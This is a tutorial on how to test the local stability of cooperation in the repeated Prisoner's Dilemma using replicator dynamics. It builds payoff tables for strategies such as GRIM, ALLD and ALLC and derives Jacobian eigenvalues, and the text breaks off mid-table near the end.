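# Testing whether cooperation is locally stable: the Jacobian of replicator dynamics

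## The game, the population and what local stability means

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through a population when the reward for each way of behaving depends on what everyone else does. Its best-known model, replicator dynamics, tracks the share of a population using each strategy. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. Biologists built the model to explain animal behaviour, and economists later applied it to people. Both have used it to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each do better by cheating. One way to test this is to add a few cheats to a population that already cooperates and see whether cooperation recovers. The Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a population changes when it is slightly out of balance, is usually enough to predict the result.

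### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and many times

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of the temptation to cheat. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

R, S, T and P stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S, and the usual example is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. Defecting is better either way, so two players who each maximize their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3. The example also satisfies 2R > T + S (6 > 5). Writers on the repeated game usually add this condition so that two players cannot do better than steady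 cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

Repetition changes the problem because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. But if both players know that the game will last exactly one hundred rounds, the last round is an ordinary one-shot game, and they defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds in early 1950, however, the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), John Nash commented on a draft of their study that a game with no fixed end is a different game, in which a player may rationally cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

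The discount factor, written δ and lying between 0 and 1, describes a game with no fixed end, and it has two readings. It can be a probability: after every round there is a chance δ that another follows. Or it can be a weight: the game never stops, but each player values the next round's payoff at δ times this round's, as someone would who could earn interest in the meantime. The arithmetic is the same. A payoff of 3 in every round is worth

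3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

on either reading, which comes to 30 when δ = 0.9. What differs is the evidence one would need to put a number on δ: how often partners meet again, or how patient they are. At δ = 0 the game is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and as δ approaches 1 the future counts for almost as much as the present.

With a constant δ, no round is ever certain to be the last. At δ = 0.9, the chance that a game goes beyond its hundredth round is about 1 in 38,000. Real relationships are limited in length, since a shopkeeper and a customer will not trade for a thousand years. If both knew a latest possible date for their final sale, the backward argument would start from that date and cooperation would unravel, so the model assumes that they know no such date.

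A strategy for the repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history. Four simple strategies recur in this literature. ALLD always defects and ALLC always cooperates. GRIM, which Nash described, cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. TFT (tit for tat) cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. GRIM and TFT are conditional cooperators because they cooperate only with those who cooperate with them.

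### A population and its strategy shares

Now replace the two players with a large population in which each member follows one fixed strategy. The strategy shares x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the proportions that follow each strategy; they are non-negative and add up to one. Members meet in random pairs, and in the repeated case a "meeting" is a whole repeated game. If strategy i earns aᵢⱼ against strategy j, its expected payoff is

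fᵢ = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

and the population's average payoff is f̄ = x₁f₁ + … + xₙfₙ. The replicator equation is then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the replicator equation to game theory in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. In their derivation, the number of individuals with strategy i grows at a per-capita rate equal to the strategy's payoff, fᵢ, so the whole population grows at the average rate f̄. Differentiating the ratio of the two numbers shows that the strategy's share of the population grows at the per-capita rate fᵢ − f̄. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the equation's name to Schuster and Sigmund, who followed Richard Dawkins.

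In the one-shot game with 80% cooperators, a cooperator earns 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and a defector earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, so the average payoff is 2.76. The share of cooperators changes at the rate 0.8 × (2.4 − 2.76) = −0.288 per unit of time.

Imitation can produce the same number as reproduction. Suppose members occasionally look at a randomly chosen other and, if the other is earning more, switch to that strategy with a probability proportional to the gap in payoff. Cooperators are 0.8 of the population, a fifth of those they look at are defectors, and the gap is 1.8, so the outflow of cooperators is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.288. No defector switches the other way. *Population games and deterministic evolutionary dynamics*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, shows that this imitation rule produces exactly the replicator equation in every game. Members therefore don't need to reason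 about the game or know its payoffs. They only need to compare their earnings with someone else's. Other plausible adjustment rules lead to different equations.

The equation also assumes a very large population. With a finite number of imitators, the shares fluctuate randomly. The same chapter gives Kurtz's theorem that, over any fixed period, the probability that the random process stays within a given small distance of the equation's solution approaches 1 as the population grows. The theorem does not extend to unlimited time, so a finite population that tracks the equation closely for a long time may still diverge from it eventually.

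The assumption of random mixing matters as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) works through some cases of Nowak and May's model, in which players on a square grid play the one-shot game only with their neighbours. With T = 2.8 and R = 1.1, defectors take over, as the replicator equation predicts. With T = 1.2 and the same R, cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating pattern, although defecting still earns a higher payoff against any given opponent. The replicator equation cannot reproduce that outcome because it assumes a well-mixed population, where cooperators cannot cluster.

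Under the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, since imitators cannot copy what nobody does. New strategies have to come from outside, and the analyst has to decide which ones to introduce.

### Standing still and coming back

A fixed point is a set of shares that the equation leaves unchanged, which happens exactly when every strategy in use earns the same payoff. A pure state, in which everyone follows one strategy, is a fixed point in any game because only one strategy is in use. So a population made up entirely of cooperators is a fixed point of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it stays cooperative forever if no defector ever appears. Being a fixed point is therefore no evidence that a state would survive a disturbance.

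Several stronger notions try to capture survival, some by comparing payoffs and some by following the motion itself.

At a Nash equilibrium no strategy, present or absent, would earn more than the average against the current shares. A strategy that ties with the average can sometimes spread. In a game where two A-players earn 2 each and every other pairing earns 1 each, a population of B-players is a Nash equilibrium because a lone A-player earns 1 like everybody else. Once there are a few A-players, though, they sometimes meet each other and earn 2, so A spreads. At a strict Nash equilibrium every alternative earns strictly less against the prevailing play, which rules out such ties. Universal defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, since a lone cooperator earns 0 where the others earn 1.

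The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea of an evolutionarily stable state. A population is in such a state if any sufficiently small group that enters with a different mixture of strategies then earns less on average than the residents. The group's mixture may earn as much as the residents' against the original population. Maynard Smith and Price's example was a contest between hawks, who fight, and doves, who retreat. If the prize adds 2 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 4, a population of half hawks and half doves is evolutionarily stable. Hawks and doves earn the same there, but a group of extra hawks makes fights more common and so earns less than the residents.

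The two remaining notions concern how the population moves. A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays as close as we like. In standard rock-paper-scissors, where a win and a loss have equal and opposite payoffs, the shares of the three strategies circle forever around one third each, without drifting away or converging. A fixed point is asymptotically stable, or locally stable, if it is Lyapunov stable and the population also returns to it after any small enough disturbance. Universal defection in the one-shot game is asymptotically stable. The population of B-players above is a Nash equilibrium but is not even Lyapunov stable.

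Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) explain in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that every strict Nash equilibrium is evolutionarily stable, every evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation, and every Lyapunov stable fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. The converses are all false. Some counterexamples come from rock-paper-scissors and the hawk-dove game. Taylor and Jonker built a less obvious one, a three-strategy game with a fixed point at shares of 15/35, 11/35 and 9/35. A small group of newcomers that mixes the first two strategies in the ratio 18 to 17 earns more than the residents, so the state is not evolutionarily stable, but the population still returns to it. Within the group, those who use the second strategy earn far more than those who use the first, and because they do not share their gains, the group does not keep its ratio. The population circles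 the fixed point and ends up closer to it than it began. Evolutionary stability is therefore stricter than asymptotic stability, which describes how the population behaves under the replicator equation.

### With two strategies a single slope decides

When a population has only two strategies, one number x describes it, and the replicator equation shrinks to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f₁ − f₂).

Let x be the share of cooperators in the one-shot game. Cooperators earn 3x and defectors earn 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x, so the difference is −(1 + x) and

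dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x) = −x + x³.

The right-hand side is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. The two endpoints alone give the same result. Near a fixed point the curve is almost straight, so the rate of change is roughly the slope multiplied by the distance from the fixed point. A negative slope makes that distance shrink exponentially, and a positive slope makes it grow. Here the slope is −1 + 3x². At x = 0, universal defection, it is −1, and a small group of cooperators dies out. At x = 1, universal cooperation, it is +2, and a small group of defectors doubles about every 0.35 units of time. In the exact solution, a population that starts with 99% cooperators has lost half of them by about time 2.5 and all but 1% by about time 6.6.

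The slope of +2 is T − R, a lone defector's payoff among cooperators minus the cooperators' payoff among themselves. The slope of −1 is S − P, a lone cooperator's payoff among defectors minus the defectors' payoff among themselves. The slope at a pure state therefore depends only on the invader's payoff against the residents and the residents' payoff against each other.

In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag earn, say, 3 each, a player who hunts stag alone earns 0, and a player who hunts hare always earns 2. The slope is 2 − 3 = −1 when everyone hunts stag and 0 − 2 = −2 when everyone hunts hare, so both states are locally stable. There is an unstable fixed point between them, where two thirds of the population hunt stag. The population moves to all stag above that point and to all hare below it. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this case bistability. The stability is only local, since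 universal stag hunting recovers if a tenth of the hunters switch to hare but not if half do. Bistability is also the pattern to hope for in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because ALLD is always a strict Nash equilibrium against conditional cooperators such as GRIM and TFT.

If the slope is exactly zero, the state may be stable or unstable. For the A-players and B-players above, dx/dt = x²(1 − x), where x is the share of A. The slope at x = 0 is zero and the state is unstable. If the equation were dx/dt = −x²(1 − x), the slope there would still be zero, but the state would be stable.

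### The question and the steps of the test

In a population of conditional cooperators all playing GRIM, everyone cooperates in every round. Suppose a few ALLD players appear. Against GRIM, each earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, whereas a cooperator would have earned 3 in every round. Whether the population returns to cooperation depends on δ, which determines how much later rounds count, and on which strategies besides ALLD may appear.

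Local stability concerns only small disturbances. Sandholm (2010), in *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics*, observes that a typical game with many strategies meets none of the known conditions for convergence from every starting point. Local conditions are far easier to satisfy because they restrict payoffs only near the equilibrium. However, meeting them does not show whether the population would return to the equilibrium after a large disturbance.

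With three or more strategies, the population can leave a fixed point in more than one direction, so a single slope is not enough to determine stability. The Jacobian is the matrix of all the slopes, and its eigenvalues are the growth rates of disturbances in particular directions.

1. List the strategies that may appear, and work out what each earns against each of the others as a function of δ.
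2. Write down the replicator equation, and find the fixed point at which the players cooperate.
3. Differentiate the rates of change with respect to the shares, and evaluate the derivatives at that point to obtain the Jacobian.
4. Keep only the eigenvalues for directions in which the shares still add up to one.
5. Read the signs. If every real part is negative, the cooperative state is locally stable; if any is positive, it is unstable. Solving these inequalities for δ gives the range in which cooperation recovers.
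6. If the largest real part is exactly zero, set the Jacobian aside and examine the payoffs or the higher-order terms directly.
7. Check how much the verdict is worth: whether it holds under other rules of change, how large a disturbance the population survives, and how far errors in measured payoffs could overturn it.

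## Writing the repeated game as a table of payoffs

The replicator equation uses a single payoff aᵢⱼ for each pair of strategies, the amount strategy i earns against strategy j. In a repeated game with no last round, each pair has an endless list of payoffs. But simple strategies soon fall into a repeating pattern, so the discounted sum of their payoffs has a short formula.

### Tracing each pair

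With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ALLD earns 5 against GRIM in the first round and 1 in every later round. The discounted total is

5 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which is 7.33 at δ = 0.7. If δ is the chance of another round, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, here 3.33. Multiplying the total by (1 − δ) therefore turns it into a payoff per round, the normalised payoff:

(1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1 = 5 − 4δ = 2.2.

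This is a weighted average, with weight 0.3 on the first round and 0.7 on all later rounds together. In the same match, GRIM earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, so its normalised payoff is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

The other pairs never change their moves. GRIM and ALLC always cooperate with themselves and each other, and earn 3. ALLD earns 1 against itself and 5 against ALLC, which earns 0. Each entry in the table is the payoff to the strategy at the start of the row.

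| | against GRIM | against ALLD | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 3 | δ = 0.7 | 3 |
| ALLD | 5 − 4δ = 2.2 | 1 | 5 |
| ALLC | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* builds the same table for two construction firms bidding for city contracts, where a high bid is cooperation and undercutting is defection. A firm that always undercuts earns 4 against GRIM at δ = 1/4 and 2 at δ = 3/4, matching the formula 5 − 4δ.

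Some pairs settle into a longer cycle, such as taking turns. If the payoffs repeat every k rounds, the total is the discounted sum of one cycle divided by 1 − δᵏ. This method works for any two strategies that finite-state machines can play because, as García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, machines with n and m states have only n × m joint states, so their play must eventually repeat.

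This table is enough to compute the replicator dynamics. In a population of 90% GRIM, 5% ALLD and 5% ALLC, GRIM earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.885. ALLD earns 2.28, ALLC earns 2.85, and the average is 2.853, so ALLD shrinks quickly, GRIM grows slowly and ALLC barely changes.

Using whole-match payoffs this way assumes that the shares change much more slowly than people play. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (You, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption is harder to satisfy as δ rises. At δ = 0.99 a match lasts a hundred rounds on average, and members who switch strategy halfway through will not earn the payoffs in the table.

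### Normalising changes the clock

Some authors skip the factor (1 − δ) and put the totals in the table. At δ = 0.7 every entry is then 3.33 times as large, and so is every difference between a strategy's payoff and the average, so the population passes through the same states 3.33 times as fast. Every eigenvalue is also multiplied by 3.33, so none changes sign.

Normalising the payoffs changes how speeds compare across values of δ, because the normalising factor, 1 − δ, depends on δ. At δ = 0.7, a rare ALLD player among GRIM players earns 2.2 per round where the others earn 3, so the share of ALLD shrinks at a rate of 0.8. At δ = 0.9 it earns 1.4, and the rate is 1.6, twice as fast. With totals, the two rates are 2.67 and 16, a sixfold difference. Which comparison is right depends on the unit of time. If a unit is one match, however long, members of the population compare totals. If a unit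 contains a fixed number of rounds, they compare payoffs per round, so the normalised table is appropriate.

### Entering costs

When a game's outcomes are costs, the payoffs are those costs multiplied by −1, because strategies with higher payoffs grow faster under the replicator equation. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma story, the outcomes are years in prison. Suppose that two prisoners who stay silent get 2 years each, two who confess get 4 each, and a lone confessor goes free while the other gets 5. The payoffs are then −2, −4, 0 and −5, each 5 less than in the running example. GRIM's normalised payoff against ALLD is 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × (−4) = −4.3, also 5 less. Subtracting 5 from every entry lowers each strategy's payoff and the average equally, so the dynamics stay the same. Without the minus signs, the strategies that lead to the most prison time would spread.

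Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, model households whose electricity costs more when they run appliances at the same time. They calculate normalised discounted costs and multiply the whole matrix by −1 to turn them into payoffs. Negative payoffs can cause trouble in simulations. For example, García and van Veelen's program picks each parent with a probability proportional to its payoff, which makes no sense if the payoff is negative.

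### Checking a finished table

Both entries for a pair come from the same match, so they must add up to the two players' combined payoff. A round in which one player exploits the other gives them T + S = 5 in total, and a round of mutual defection gives them 2. When GRIM plays ALLD, exploitation has weight 0.3 and mutual defection has weight 0.7, so the combined payoff is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9, which matches the entries 2.2 and 0.7. A strategy without random moves always makes the same move as its copy, so its payoff against itself must lie between P = 1 and R = 3.

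At δ = 0 only the first move counts, so the table must reduce to the one-shot game. The rows for GRIM and ALLC both become (3, 0, 3), and the row for ALLD becomes (5, 1, 5). ALLD then has the highest payoff in every column, which would not be true if the rows and columns were swapped. As δ approaches 1, the opening moves stop mattering and each entry approaches the average payoff of the pattern the pair settles into. GRIM and ALLD both approach 1 against each other.

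A computer can also simulate the match round by round. Stopping after n rounds omits a total weight of δⁿ. At δ = 0.7, the omitted weight is 0.0008 after 20 rounds, but at δ = 0.99 it takes almost 690 rounds to fall to 0.001.

### Which strategies to admit

The choice of strategies usually affects the result of the stability test more than anything else in the table. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated the same evolutionary process with different strategy sets, in populations of 1,000 with frequent mutation and no discounting. One set contained the 16 strategies that respond to the last round in a fixed way, apart from rare errors. With these, populations reached the highest possible payoff only in some games where exploiting a cooperator brings no advantage, and never in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When strategies could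 cooperate with any probability after each outcome, populations reached it in every Prisoner's Dilemma that Nowak tried. They also did so with the 65,536 strategies that respond in a fixed way to the last two rounds.

**A few named strategies.** A short list keeps the table small enough to work out by hand, and it can reflect what people do. In *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, Ioannou and Romero (2014) used a learning model that approximates how human subjects play, and GRIM appeared most often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the analyst may leave out a strategy that would change the result. You et al. used ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move, and had players make the wrong move 1% of the time. A population in which everyone played win-stay, lose-shift was locally stable when the cost of cooperating was less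 than about half the benefit it gave. Without that strategy, the equations for the other three stay the same if one reverses time and swaps ALLC with ALLD. A population of only TFT players therefore cannot be locally stable, because it would have to attract nearby populations both forwards and backwards in time.

The table can include every strategy that gives a fixed response to the opponent's last move. Each consists of a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection, which makes 2³ = 8 strategies. Because the list follows from a rule, the analyst cannot overlook an inconvenient strategy that belongs on it. The list leaves out GRIM, which must also remember whether it has defected itself. If strategies can respond to both players' last moves, each has five instructions, which makes 2⁵ = 32 strategies, including GRIM.

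Perera and colleagues started with the eight strategies and kept the three that appear in Nash equilibria. This makes the dynamics easier to follow, but a strategy can affect them without being part of any equilibrium. In the running table, ALLC is in no equilibrium where each player uses a single strategy, because the best response to it is ALLD, but dropping it would hide its tie with GRIM.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, give each player a fixed list of m moves, the last of which repeats forever. There are 2ᵐ such lists, and every payoff has a simple formula. In an ordinary repeated game these players could not punish anyone, so defection would always win. Russell and colleagues therefore assume that a pair starts again from the first move whenever the two players' moves differ. They argue that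 short lists may suit real life, where the first few meetings often settle how people treat each other.

The length of the list of moves can decide whether cooperation survives. With two moves and the running payoffs, a population that defects once and then cooperates forever earns 1 + 2δ per round. A permanent defector alternates between 1 and 5 against it and earns (1 + 5δ)/(1 + δ), which is more than the population earns at every δ between 0 and 1. With three moves, the population can defect twice before it cooperates. At δ = 0.9, its members then earn 2.62, a permanent defector earns 2.20, and every other list earns less than 2.20.

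**Strategies with random moves.** These allow for forgiveness and mistakes, and they need a slightly different calculation. A round has four possible outcomes, and the two strategies determine a 4 × 4 matrix M of probabilities for moving from one outcome to the next. If v is the row of probabilities for the first round, the discounted weights of the four outcomes are

w = (1 − δ) v (I − δM)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these weights by the four payoffs and adding gives the table entry. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) accordingly defines a strategy that remembers one round as a first move plus a rule for responding. Nowak's simulations have no discounting, so the first move drops out and only the long-run frequencies of the outcomes count. A table built that way cannot show how stability depends on δ.

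For example, a generous version of TFT might forgive one defection in three. Against it, ALLD earns 5 in the first round and an average of 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2.33 in each later round. At δ = 0.7, ALLD's discounted average is 3.13 per round, more than the 3 that the generous players earn among themselves. Against GRIM, ALLD earns only 2.2.

There are infinitely many such strategies, so a finite table can only hold a sample. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a computer experiment with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to TFT that the experimenters added by hand. Strategies close to ALLD spread first, then the one close to TFT, and finally the one closest to the generous strategy above. Success at one stage did not reliably predict success at the next, because the mixture of opponents had changed.

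### Strategies outside the table

Eigenvalues from a table apply only to the strategies in it. They can show that GRIM is stable against ALLD at δ = 0.7, but not that cooperation in general is stable at that δ. A strategy missing from the table could invade by earning more than the residents, or it could earn exactly as much and change the population so that a third strategy can invade.

*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (2026), by LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, builds on a theorem by Levínský and co-authors. The theorem implies that any strategy that depends only on the last round has a best response that also depends only on the last round and uses no random moves. Checking the 32 strategies above is therefore enough to know whether any strategy, however complicated, does better against GRIM than GRIM itself. At δ = 0.7 nothing earns more than 3 against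 GRIM. LaPorte and colleagues call a set of strategies "best-reply-complete" if it contains a best response to each of its members. The running table has this property, since the best response to GRIM is either GRIM or ALLD, depending on δ, and the best response to the other two is ALLD.

Ties are harder to exclude. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, admit every rule that assigns a move to every possible history. Many of these rules, of which ALLC is the simplest, behave just like GRIM while everyone cooperates and differ only in how they would respond to a defection. In a finite population, such a rule can spread by chance until a defector can exploit it, which García and van Veelen call an indirect invasion. They proved that when δ is large enough, every equilibrium can be invaded this way.

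Universal defection is vulnerable too. A strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent ties with ALLD, because both defect in every round. A third strategy cooperates twice and then copies its opponent. At δ = 0.7, it earns 0.49 against ALLD and 2.1 against the first strategy, which earns 1 against itself. Once about 32% of the population use the first strategy, players using the third earn more than everyone else.

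In García and van Veelen's simulations, mutation could produce a finite machine of any size, and populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. An earlier paper, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), found that paths out of equilibrium lead towards both more and less cooperation, and that populations are reasonably cooperative on average. Cooperation therefore need not be rare even though no strategy is permanently stable.

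Penalising complicated strategies changes which ones are stable. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) admits every finite machine and subtracts a small penalty for each internal state from the normalised payoff. GRIM needs two states and ALLC one, so ALLC earns slightly more than GRIM in a population of GRIM players. Schlag showed that ALLD is then the only single strategy that is locally stable against all the others. However, as players become more patient (δ approaches 1) and the penalty approaches 0, the share of GRIM players needed to overturn universal defection shrinks to zero.

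## Deriving the Jacobian and the eigenvalues that count

The payoff table determines how fast each strategy's share changes at any state of the population. A test of local stability needs only the rates near the cooperative state, where a much simpler equation gives almost the same values.

### Keeping only the linear terms

Start with a population of GRIM players in which a share y has switched to ALLD. With the running payoffs at δ = 0.7, GRIM earns 3 − 2.3y and ALLD earns 2.2 − 1.2y, so the replicator equation becomes

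dy/dt = y(1 − y)(−0.8 + 1.1y) = −0.8y + 1.9y² − 1.1y³.

Linearisation keeps the first term of the right-hand side and drops the rest, which is accurate only when y is small. At y = 0.01 the first term is −0.0080 and the full right-hand side is −0.0078, but at y = 0.1 they are −0.080 and −0.062. The linearised equation has the solution y(t) = y(0)e^(−0.8t), so a small group of ALLD players halves about every 0.87 units of time.

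With more strategies, a disturbance is a list of numbers: how far each share has moved from its value at the fixed point. Call the fixed point q and the disturbance z. The rates of change at q + z are then

V(q + z) = Jz + a remainder,

where J is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of dxᵢ/dt with respect to xⱼ at q. There is no constant term, because all the rates are zero at a fixed point. The remainder shrinks faster than z does, so close to q the disturbance follows dz/dt = Jz almost exactly.

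In general, this equation changes both the size and the proportions of a disturbance, but a disturbance along an eigenvector keeps its proportions. If Jv = λv and λ is real, a disturbance in the direction v changes in size as e^(λt), so the eigenvalue λ is its growth rate. Eigenvalues can come in complex pairs a ± ib. The population then spirals, with b setting how fast it turns, and the size of the disturbance changes as e^(at). In both cases, the sign of the eigenvalue's real part determines whether the disturbance grows.

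The fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues that count have negative real parts and unstable if any of them has a positive real part. If the largest real part is zero, the linear test is inconclusive.

Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, bases the test on the Hartman–Grobman theorem. If none of the eigenvalues that count has a zero real part, the theorem gives a continuous, reversible mapping between the paths of the original equation near the fixed point and those of the linear one. The mapping can turn a spiral into a direct approach, but it cannot turn a path that approaches the fixed point into one that leaves it. If the fixed point is stable, the population also returns to it at an exponential rate. If it is unstable, most nearby populations move away, though some may return, such as those that contain none of the strategy that would grow.

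The inconclusive case arises because the linear equation predicts no movement in some direction, so the dropped terms determine the outcome. In the earlier examples, they make x = 0 unstable when dx/dt = x²(1 − x) and stable when dx/dt = −x²(1 − x).

Another way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the population approaches the fixed point. This can work when linearisation is inconclusive, but finding such a function takes guesswork. Linearisation only requires the rates of change to be smooth, which they always are in the replicator equation for a payoff table, since they are polynomials in the shares.

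### Differentiating the replicator equation

Applying the product rule to dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) gives

Jᵢⱼ = xᵢ(aᵢⱼ − ∂f̄/∂xⱼ), plus fᵢ − f̄ when i = j.

The average payoff f̄ depends on xⱼ in two ways. Players of strategy j contribute their own payoff, fⱼ, and they are also opponents for everyone else. Hence

∂f̄/∂xⱼ = fⱼ + (x₁a₁ⱼ + x₂a₂ⱼ + … + xₙaₙⱼ).

If payoffs depend nonlinearly on the shares, the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ replaces each payoff-table entry aᵢⱼ.

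The Jacobian simplifies at a pure state, where everyone plays strategy i. The share xᵢ is 1, the average payoff is aᵢᵢ, and a rare player of strategy j earns aⱼᵢ. In the row of an absent strategy j, every off-diagonal entry is zero because xⱼ = 0, and the diagonal entry is aⱼᵢ − aᵢᵢ. In the row of the resident strategy i, the entry in column k is −aₖᵢ.

For a population of GRIM players at δ = 0.7, the payoffs against GRIM are 3 for GRIM, 2.2 for ALLD and 3 for ALLC. The Jacobian is therefore

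| | GRIM | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | −3 | −2.2 | −3 |
| ALLD | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| ALLC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the entries below the diagonal are zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries: −3, −0.8 and 0. The −3 does not count, for reasons explained below. Each of the other two is an invader's payoff minus the residents' payoff: 2.2 − 3 = −0.8 for ALLD and 3 − 3 = 0 for ALLC.

We can check the eigenvalue −0.8 by replacing 1% of the GRIM players with ALLD players, a disturbance of (−0.01, 0.01, 0). Multiplying it by the matrix gives (0.008, −0.008, 0), which is −0.8 times the disturbance. If 2% of the population also switch to ALLC, then under the linear equation the ALLD players still die out at the same rate and the ALLC players stay at 2%.

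An eigenvalue of this kind is a transversal eigenvalue: the initial growth rate of an absent strategy when a few players introduce it. The general rule for a pure state is

transversal eigenvalue of strategy j = aⱼᵢ − aᵢᵢ,

the same difference in payoffs that gave the slope with two strategies. It gives the eigenvalues of all three pure states in the running table.

| Everyone plays | GRIM invades at | ALLD invades at | ALLC invades at | Result |
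|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | – | −0.8 | 0 | inconclusive |
| ALLD | −0.3 | – | −1 | stable |
| ALLC | 0 | +2 | – | unstable |

Checking whether a pure state is stable therefore requires only the resident strategy's column in the payoff table, not the full Jacobian. If the diagonal entry is larger than every other entry in the column, all the transversal eigenvalues are negative and the state is stable. Such a state is a strict Nash equilibrium, which is why strict Nash equilibria are always locally stable. If some other entry is larger than the diagonal one, the state is unstable. More generally, Hofbauer and Sigmund note that a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of its transversal eigenvalues is positive.

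The GRIM state fails to be strict only because ALLC also earns 3. Without ALLC in the table, the only remaining transversal eigenvalue would be −0.8, and GRIM would pass the test. This eigenvalue depends on δ, so requiring it to be negative gives a minimum discount factor.

### The eigenvalue to discard

With three strategies, the Jacobian is 3 × 3 and has three eigenvalues. The population can move in only two independent directions because the shares must add up to one. The remaining eigenvalue describes a change in that total, which cannot happen.

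To see where it comes from, add up the replicator equation over all strategies without assuming that the shares sum to one. If their total is S, then

dS/dt = f̄ − f̄S = f̄(1 − S).

If S were slightly more than one, the excess would change at a rate of −f̄ times its size. The full Jacobian therefore always has an eigenvalue equal to minus the average payoff. At the GRIM state the average payoff is 3, which explains the eigenvalue of −3.

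Each column of J also sums to −3 (the second is −2.2 − 0.8). Multiplying J from the left by a row of ones therefore gives −f̄ times that row, so the vector of ones is a left eigenvector. The ordinary (right) eigenvector for −3 is (1, 0, 0), which adds GRIM players without removing anyone else. No real population can change this way, because the shares must sum to one. Any eigenvector with a different eigenvalue has components that sum to zero, so it lies in the tangent space, the set of directions that keep the sum of the shares at one.

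Here the extra eigenvalue does no harm, because a negative number cannot make a stable state look unstable. That is a matter of luck. Subtract 4 from every payoff in the table, which leaves the movement of the shares exactly as it was. The average payoff at the GRIM state falls to −1, and the Jacobian becomes

| | GRIM | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
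| ALLC | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalues are now +1, −0.8 and 0. Applying the test to all three would make the GRIM state look unstable, although nothing about the population has changed. Games that record costs as negative payoffs have this problem whenever the average payoff is negative. For example, when the Prisoner's Dilemma is scored in years in prison, two silent prisoners get −2 each, so the extra eigenvalue at the cooperative state is +2.

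One remedy is to drop a share before differentiating. Replace the share of GRIM by 1 − y − z, where y and z are the shares of ALLD and ALLC, and write equations for y and z only. There is also a shortcut if the full Jacobian is already available. Raising one share now automatically lowers the dropped share by the same amount, so subtract the dropped strategy's column from each of the other columns, and then delete its row and column. Dropping GRIM leaves a 2 × 2 matrix with −0.8 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dropping ALLC instead leaves

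| | GRIM | ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 0 | 0.8 |
| ALLD | 0 | −0.8 |

with the same eigenvalues, 0 and −0.8. The choice of share makes no difference, but the subtraction does. Deleting the ALLC row and column from the original matrix without subtracting first leaves −3 and −0.8 on the diagonal. That keeps the eigenvalue that should go and loses the zero that should stay, so the GRIM state appears to pass the test.

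The other remedy treats all the strategies alike, which is convenient on a computer. It multiplies J on the right by the projection matrix Φ = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where 1 is the column of ones. This removes from any disturbance the part that would change the total. In practice it means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row. At the GRIM state the result is

| | GRIM | ALLD | ALLC |
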